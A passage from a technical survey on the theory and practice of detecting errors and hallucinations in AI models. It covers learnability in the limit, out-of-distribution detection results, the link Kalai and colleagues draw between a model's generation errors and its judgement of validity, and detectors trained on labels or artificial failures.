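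In the game, the detector must also give one verdict on everything a model can produce, whereas most failure detectors judge one answer at a time. Judging single answers is easy in the limit, even without labelled errors, because the detector can flag every statement that hasn't yet appeared among the true examples. Every true statement eventually appears there and no false one does, so the verdict on any given statement is eventually right. But at any finite time, the detector also flags every true statement it hasn't seen. Success or failure in the limit is therefore weak evidence about error rates after a given amount of data.

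Weaker labels can also help. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from pairs of statements in which one is true and the other false, but the learner doesn't know which. But suppose the two candidate languages are a₁, a₂, a₃, … and b₁, b₂, b₃, …, and they share no statements. One true example would identify the language, but the pairs (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on fit both languages, however many the learner sees.

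Pairs can be better than true examples when some of the data are wrong. Suppose exactly one statement is false and the learner has to find it. If the supposedly true examples may include one false statement, the learner could see every statement and still be unable to tell which is false. But every correct pair contains the false statement, so the learner can find it even if any finite number of pairs are wrong. Li and colleagues study how to identify the true statements, which is enough to detect hallucinations in the game.

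Another way to relax the problem is to consider how often a model errs. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) do this for models that generate statements, and show that some collections of languages are learnable only if the model is allowed to keep making errors forever, even though the share of errors can fall to zero. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a similar change for detectors, requiring them only to recognise whether the share of hallucinations is above some limit.

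### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector trained on successes often works by recognising unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study when this is possible with finite data. The detector trains only on familiar inputs and must later separate them from unfamiliar ones. The task counts as learnable if, with enough data, the detector's expected error gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error. The same amount of data must be enough for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions considered.

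This is impossible if nothing limits how familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. In our own example, familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of all inputs in use are unfamiliar, and these are spread evenly either below 0.5 or above it. Raising an alarm below 0.5 is the best rule if the unfamiliar inputs are there, with an error rate of 25%, but the same rule is wrong in 75% of cases if they are above 0.5. Any rule's error rate averages 50% over the two possibilities, and we cannot tell which one is true from familiar data, however much we have.

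An extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), shows that even when overlap is ruled out, detectors built from fully connected neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. It concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that ruling out overlap between in-distribution and OOD data isn't enough to make OOD detection learnable, even if the amount of data needed can depend on the distribution. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The table shows which further assumptions make the task learnable.

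| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable if the amount of data can vary | Learnable with one amount of data for all distributions |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | yes | yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| Familiar or unfamiliar inputs have a smooth density | yes | yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
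| Familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) | no, in two or more dimensions | no |
| Convex region, and familiar inputs have a density | yes | no |

The method is simple if there is a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs lie between 0 and 10, and unfamiliar ones are more than 1 away from any of them. The detector accepts everything within 1 of a training example and raises an alarm on the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it sees more examples.

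We calculate that 74 examples are enough to keep the expected false-alarm rate below 5%, whatever the distribution of the familiar inputs. The same calculation gives about 1,700 examples for points in a square with sides of 10, and about 8 quadrillion in ten dimensions. FAIL-Detect's observations have between 274 and 6,732 dimensions, so a guarantee of this kind is useless for them. A detector may still do well if the data are simpler than the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that this may be why practical methods work.

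Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can be a poor failure detector. The towel-folding robot failed in 4% of runs under normal conditions and in 42% when it started with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula nearby. If half of all runs had the unfamiliar start, a detector that flagged exactly those runs would miss 9% of failures and raise false alarms on 38% of successful runs.

### A model's errors and its judgement of validity

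*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links how often a model generates errors to how well it can judge whether statements are valid. The result concerns base models, which have learned from a large body of text but had no further training. It assumes that this text contains no errors.

They turn the model into a judge. Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible but wrong ones, and |V| and |E| their sizes. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test is an equal mix of valid statements, drawn as in the training text, and wrong ones drawn uniformly at random from E. The inequality is

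share of errors generated ≥ 2 × (judge's share of wrong verdicts) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model generates statements that the judge accepts and how often such statements occur in the training distribution. Because the test contains equal shares of valid and invalid statements, the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to twice its share of wrong verdicts.

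The proof adds up errors from two sources. The first is the wrong statements that the judge accepts. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least as large a share of its output as the judge's miss rate. The second is the errors among the statements that the judge rejects. Rejected statements make up a share of the output equal to the judge's false-alarm rate, to within δ. Each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of the rejected share is errors.

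Suppose a model is asked for people's birthdays. It always gives the right date for 80% of people, and for the rest it picks each of the 365 dates with probability 1/365. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the judge accepts dates with a probability above 1/364. It rejects every wrong date, so its miss rate is zero, but it also rejects the right date for the other 20% of people, so its false-alarm rate is 20%. The model is perfectly calibrated at this threshold, so the inequality gives a generation error of at least 19.7%, and the actual error is 19.9%.

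Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the error rate for arbitrary facts of this kind. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. But the inequality doesn't make hallucinations inevitable for every system. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ because it doesn't imitate the range of its training text.

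The inequality sets no minimum error rate for a separate detector. In the birthday example, the model hallucinates in a fifth of its answers, but an alarm on every answer with a probability below 1/364 would catch all of these errors. The only false alarms would be for lucky guesses, about one answer in 1,800. If the model had learned some wrong dates with confidence, a detector couldn't find those errors from the model's probabilities, but it could with access to a birth register.

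The inequality also implies that if a well-calibrated model rarely generates errors, its probabilities must be good at separating valid statements from random errors. But they may be much worse at separating valid statements from the model's own errors, which are wrong statements it assigned enough probability to generate.

Kalai and colleagues describe generating valid statements as harder than judging validity, but the opposite seems true in the hallucination-detection game. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a model can always learn in the limit to generate new true statements if every candidate language is infinite. The two results are compatible because a model in the game can keep to a narrow range of safe statements, while a calibrated base model has to imitate the variety of its training text.

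Cryptographic assumptions yield further limits on filters that must run efficiently, because some properties of a text can be infeasible to compute.

### Labels, tools and narrower tasks

The theoretical results differ in the cases they cover, the data they allow and the errors they limit.

| Result | Cases covered | Data | Errors limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal calibration on successes | average over calibration sets | finite | false alarms only |
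| Game of Karbasi and colleagues | worst case over truths, models and orders of examples | unlimited | neither rate; one verdict on a whole model |
| Learnability of unfamiliar inputs | worst case over a set of distributions | finite | sum of both rates, weighted by prevalence |
| Inequality of Kalai and colleagues | any base model with error-free training text | none needed beyond training | sum of both rates, for one judge and random errors |

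None of these theorems gives a minimum miss rate for a particular detector on a particular task, whereas total variation distance gives a minimum for the sum of the miss and false-alarm rates. Real detectors can also use information that the theorems exclude. For example, a calculator can check sums without labelled mistakes because it encodes the rule that separates right answers from wrong ones.

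Human labels can show when errors begin as well as what they look like. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses model answers in which people marked each hallucinated passage. We calculate from its estimates that a hallucination begins about once every 227 correct tokens and lasts about 11 tokens on average, so a detector meant to interrupt one has very little time to act.

Developers can also train a detector for a single field. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) does this for questions about satellite and aerial images, using examples labelled with the type of hallucination and the evidence for it. *MEND* (2026) needs no labels to detect errors in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. It works best when the environment's next state is nearly certain, because wrong predictions are then easier to spot.

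Artificial failures are another substitute when real ones are scarce. *HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector on 4,350 restored images, many with invented details added on purpose. On new artificial cases, its AUROC was 0.91 for details that contradicted the original measurement and 0.77 for those consistent with it. On the real output of image-restoration models, it was 0.73. Training on artificial failures can thus help a detector find real ones, but a miss rate measured on artificial failures may be far too low. A developer with only a few dozen real failures could train on artificial ones and save the real ones for setting the threshold.
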